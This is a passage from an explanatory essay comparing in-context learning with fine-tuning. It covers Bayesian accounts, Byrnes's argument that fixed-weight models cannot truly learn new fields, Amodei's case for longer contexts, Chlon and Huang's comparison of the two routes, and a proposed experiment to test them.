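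This account explains why in-context learning is so fast, but it also implies that no number of examples can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. The range of hypotheses can still be very wide. A transformer trained on random straight lines can fit a line that wasn't in its training data, because training has in effect given it a prior over all lines. The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts may be compatible. Shen and colleagues cite work by Akyürek and colleagues in which small transformers solved regression problems much as gradient descent would, while larger ones came closer to the ideal Bayesian answer.

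The evidence for the Bayesian account in language models is mixed. Dherin and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that random labels on the examples did little harm to smaller models, as if the examples only identified the task, but that large models began to learn from the altered labels. De Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, although the model relies on its prior knowledge and the examples instead of explicitly encoding what it observes. It is therefore still uncertain how in-context learning works in large models and how far they can depart from what they learned in pretraining.

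### Could a textbook in the context replace training?

That uncertainty matters for continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a model with fixed weights can't do the most important kind of continual learning. He distinguishes keeping track of information from acquiring knowledge, by which he means new ways of thinking about the world. He argues that no system of notes could give a 15-year-old the abilities of someone with 20 years' experience in a field, and that no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

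Byrnes's test case is a textbook about a field of science wildly different from anything in the training data. He is confident that a model with the whole book in its context, but no change to its weights, would not be able to understand the field, criticize it and build on it. He accepts that future models might reproduce what a group of brilliant people could do in a minute. He cites von Oswald and colleagues for the idea that a context can imitate a few weight updates, but doubts that it can imitate a hundred years of them.

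Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment about a deep Q-network, a program that learns Atari games by repeatedly changing its own weights. Someone trains a transformer to predict the program's moves as it improves over a million steps, then freezes the transformer's weights and has it continue from there. To stay accurate, the transformer would have to reproduce the effects of all the later weight changes using only its own activations. An ideal learner that considered every possible program could find the Atari program, but training a transformer searches only through transformers. Byrnes thinks that letting the transformer reason in writing wouldn't change the conclusion. He also says the conclusion doesn't rule out language models reaching superintelligence.

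Fixed weights aren't a barrier in principle, however. A computer's processor doesn't change when it runs a learning program, because the program and everything it learns are in memory. A transformer that writes notes and reads them back could, in theory, work the same way, but it would be too slow to be practical. If a network has a million weights and the model writes one token per weight for each update, a million updates would take a trillion tokens, or over 600 years at 50 tokens per second. A model with access to a computer could run the training program there instead, but that would be learning by gradient descent again.

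This makes the argument strong against copying a long learning process step by step. It is weaker against the textbook case, because a textbook already states the concepts that took its field decades to develop, so a student can learn them without repeating every failed experiment. The imitation argument also doesn't fully cover today's strongest models, because developers also train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards success and not just resemblance to a text.

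None of the experiments described so far used a textbook on a wholly new field. CL-bench, with its invented laws and programming languages, comes closest. Models did poorly on it when it was released, though stronger ones might do better. However, a set of regulations has far fewer interlocking new ideas than a science does.

### The case for longer contexts

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more optimistic about learning from context. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he compared in-context learning to the way people learn on the job, but called it a little weaker and shorter-term. He said a million tokens is a lot, since a person would need days or weeks to read that much. For example, a new programmer might take six months to understand a company's code, while a model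 can read the code into its context.

Amodei thinks that the broad knowledge models get from training, combined with in-context learning, "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. He isn't sure, but he expects the two to get most of the way there. Anthropic is also working on models that keep learning on the job, and he saw a good chance of solving this within a year or two. Longer contexts were one of several ideas he had in mind.

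Patel objected that code is unusual because it comes with a written record of nearly everything a newcomer needs. His video editors, by contrast, spend months learning his taste and his audience's preferences. He also mentioned reports that models get worse as contexts grow. Amodei replied that this can happen when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. He considered the remaining problems to be engineering ones, such as finding room for the cache.

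A rough calculation shows the size of that engineering problem. At 250 words a minute, a person takes about 50 hours to read a million tokens, or a little over a working week. In twenty years of full-time reading, they would get through almost 800 million tokens. At the 0.33 MB per token given earlier for Llama-3-70B, the cache for that text would need about 250 terabytes. More compact caches or summaries of old text would help, though summaries lose information.

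Byrnes and Amodei disagree less than it may seem, because they have different tasks in mind. Amodei mostly discusses work that people already do, where much of what a newcomer lacks is information about a particular company or project. Byrnes asks what the geniuses would produce if someone sealed their data center for a century. He thinks they should emerge with entirely new sciences, and that longer contexts wouldn't make this possible. Amodei could be right about the economic value of in-context learning even if Byrnes is right about its limits. Neither offers an experiment that would settle the matter.

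### Notes, adapters and retraining

Some replies to Byrnes rely on external memory. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and stored notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Updating the weights at runtime usually causes forgetting or achieves very little with the small amount of useful data available. The essay expresses fair confidence in this thesis, but its proposal for training models to manage their memories is an untested sketch.

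Byrnes doesn't count such a system as real continual learning, because a database stores information without giving the model new ways of thinking. One reader responded that the database might contain the practical knowledge of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet. This leaves the question open, because the model would still have to understand those textbooks from its context, and it would need to have the new ideas before it could write them.

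Other critics point to adapters such as those produced by Doc-to-LoRA, which stores a document in a model's weights in under a second. This shows that weight updates can be fast, but not that fixed weights are enough, since an adapter changes the weights. Doc-to-LoRA has also so far only stored the contents of documents, often with a large loss of accuracy. A third group of critics agrees that fixed weights are too limiting but expects a modest remedy, such as occasional fine-tuning on the model's own reasoning, to work.

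This last position treats in-context learning and fine-tuning as complementary. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes current models as having two kinds of memory, the weights and the context, with no path between them. It suggests that methods for connecting them may be closer than people assume.

Learning in context might also make weight updates safer. In the 2026 talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan presented tests of the hypothesis that a model can update its weights in a more targeted way if it can infer its current task from the context. Contextual shadowing could be one way this happens. It is a drawback when the aim is to store a text, but it could protect old knowledge when the new information is needed only briefly.

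### Four meanings of "better"

The claim that runtime learning is better than gradient descent could mean any of the following:

- It needs fewer examples.
- The model can use what it has learned more flexibly.
- It can eventually reach better predictions.
- It doesn't depend on gradient descent.

For individual facts, in-context learning needs fewer examples, often just one. The regression experiments suggest why it can be so fast. In the earlier calculation, a learning rate of 0.2 moved the prediction halfway to the right answer, 6, but a rate of 0.4 would have moved it all the way in one step. Von Oswald and colleagues found that training on many related problems sets the rate to suit those problems. Pretraining may similarly prepare a language model for the kinds of things texts tend to contain.

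In-context learning has a smaller advantage, or none, when the material is unlike anything in pretraining. Ghosh and colleagues found that most models learned artificial languages better from fine-tuning than from the same number of strings in context. The models were fairly small, but the result fits the Bayesian account, in which a learner is fast only if it starts with a suitable hypothesis.

There is also good evidence that models use knowledge in their context more flexibly. In the controlled comparisons, they were usually better at reversing and combining facts in their context than facts from fine-tuning. A weight update that the model recomputes for each token can depend on the question, while a fine-tuned model uses the same changed weights for every question. However, a model in the middle of a task often overlooks a rule in its context if the request doesn't mention it. Fine-tuning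 can also be flexible, as in *Connecting the Dots*, where models named a city that no training document mentioned.

### Which route can reach better predictions?

The information in the data limits both routes equally. Chlon and Huang use this to compare them, building on their split of the gain into stored information, prior repair and decoding loss. Prior repair is the same for both routes, so it cancels out when one gain is subtracted from the other:

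gain in context − gain from fine-tuning = (storage loss in weights − storage loss in context) + (decoding loss in weights − decoding loss in context)

Storage loss is the relevant information that doesn't get into the cache or the weights. If the data fits in a transformer's context window, the cache has no storage loss. Fine-tuning can then outperform in-context learning only by using the information better, and its advantage can't exceed the in-context decoding loss. If the data doesn't fit, fine-tuning can also do better by storing information the cache left out.

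They tested this with a transformer of about 104,000 parameters, trained to solve regression problems in context. They limited the window to 8 or 16 examples and gave fine-tuning up to 1,024. The results followed the theory:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| All examples fit in the window | In-context learning won by 2.7 to 7.0 bits per query, and every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the model worse |
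| Window of 8 examples | Fine-tuning won from 128 examples onwards |
| Window of 16 examples | Fine-tuning won from 256 examples onwards |

With 1,024 examples, fine-tuning gained 10.7 bits out of a possible 11.5. The model had trained specifically to learn these problems in context, which favours in-context learning when all the examples fit in the context window. The result still shows that the better method can depend on the amount of data.

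Fine-tuning can work better than in-context learning even when all the text fits in the context window. When GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had four Shakespeare passages in its context, fine-tuning on the same passages saved 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token more than reading them. GPT-2 must therefore have failed to use at least that much of the information in its context. Chlon and Huang attribute this to prior repair, meaning that the model had the passages in context but didn't fully adjust its general expectations to them. A stronger model might adjust fully.

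Their analysis also shows that fine-tuning doesn't add storage. A full fine-tune changes the same weights that hold the model's earlier knowledge, so old and new information share a fixed capacity. This theoretical limit needn't explain the forgetting seen in practice, which Kaplan and colleagues linked to overlapping names.

Chlon and Huang's paper is a preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. Most of its experiments use models of shapes, tables or air pressure instead of language. Chlon and Huang can certify which route will do better only when they know exactly how much information the data contains about the answers, and nobody knows this for ordinary text. They also offer a statistical test that needs only each route's predictions on held-out questions. Across 32 comparisons with GPT-2, it picked the better route in 61,948 of 64,000 runs and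 the worse one in 4. But the test requires running both routes first, so it can't predict which will be better.

The measure also doesn't count compute. If an answer follows from a text after fifty steps of reasoning, the text already contains all the information needed. Working through the steps reduces decoding loss but adds no information about the world. At runtime, a model can improve its predictions a great deal by reasoning over its context, but only up to the limit of what it can infer from that context and its earlier training.

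The theory gives no general reason to expect runtime learning at its best to outperform fine-tuning at its best. If the data fits in the context window, an ideal in-context learner could match any model fine-tuned on it. Fine-tuning can also draw on more data than the window holds, provided that training stores the data in a usable form.

### Can runtime learning do without gradient descent?

The idea that runtime learning is independent of gradient descent has the least support. Von Oswald and colleagues describe learning on two time scales, in which slow training over many problems adjusts the weights and produces a model that can adapt quickly to a new one. Their single layer needed thousands of training steps to learn to imitate one gradient step. Lampinen and colleagues gave small models perfect retrieval, but the models still had to learn how to use it from suitable training documents.

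A model trained by gradient descent can be better than gradient descent at some tasks. For example, it can learn a new fact at runtime faster than it would through further gradient descent. Amodei compares pretraining to something between evolution and human learning. Evolution similarly produced the human brain, which can learn a telephone number in seconds, something evolution could never do.

The useful comparison is therefore between in-context learning and fine-tuning as ways for an already trained model to take in something new. The model's existing picture of the world came almost entirely from gradient descent.

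### When reasoning should beat a gradient step

An ordinary gradient step changes the weights to make a piece of text more likely, but it doesn't work out what follows from the text. Suppose the text reports that the director Daphne Barrington has retired. With this sentence in its context, a model can use what it has already learned about retirement to infer that a festival should stop expecting a new film from her, and that any list of working directors that includes her is out of date. After a gradient step on the same sentence, the model might connect Barrington with retirement and still include her in a list of working directors.

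Reasoning should therefore do better when the consequences follow from what the model knows and the model has some reason to look for them. When reasoning, the model can also use a thousand tokens on an important implication and none on the rest. It can compare a claim with other evidence before accepting it, whereas next-token training makes a false sentence more likely just as readily as a true one. Models don't always make that comparison. For example, wrong answers in the largest LLaMA model's prompt lowered its accuracy on other questions.

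Longer derivations are also less reliable. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors go uncorrected, a 5-step derivation is right about 77% of the time and a 50-step one about 8%. Long derivations therefore need checks on intermediate results, such as running code or comparing several attempts.

Conclusions a model reaches at runtime improve its picture of the world only while they remain in its context. An operator can train the model on them to make them last, but should check them first because training also stores any mistakes.

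### When many small updates should win

This changes when the model has no prior knowledge of which pattern to look for. Suppose each observation records 1,000 yes-or-no features, and the outcome depends on some combination of two. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so a model that used 100 tokens to reason about each would need about 50 million tokens to consider them all.

Gradient descent can search many possibilities at once. A single step calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and by the earlier rule of thumb it takes only about three times as much compute as reading the text. Over many observations, the network can develop a feature that nobody has named. Gradient descent can also miss patterns, especially when a pattern combines two features that are uninformative on their own. But it is well suited to large amounts of weak evidence, as the results of pretraining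 show.

Reasoning can still work well when there are many observations. To estimate a coin's bias, a model can count the heads or write a program to do it, whether there are a hundred flips or a million. Reasoning is harder when the model doesn't know what to count. A capable model might still propose good candidates from experience in other fields, as scientists do, and test them with code. It would then need far fewer than 499,500 attempts.

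There is little direct evidence on whether fine-tuning can build new concepts from a modest amount of data. The models in *Connecting the Dots* only had to identify a city they had already learned about, and the experiments with word grids didn't test fine-tuning.

Researchers could test this directly by leaving an entire field out of a model's pretraining data, perhaps a branch of mathematics with few links to others. They could then give one copy of the model the field's textbook in context, with unlimited room for notes and reasoning, and fine-tune a second copy on the book. A third copy could write exercises and explanations from the book and train on those. The test given to all three should include problems that the book doesn't solve, and some that need a concept it never introduces. If the copy with fixed weights could develop such a concept and keep building on it, that would count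 heavily against Byrnes. The results would support him if that copy could only answer questions close to the text while a trained copy went further.
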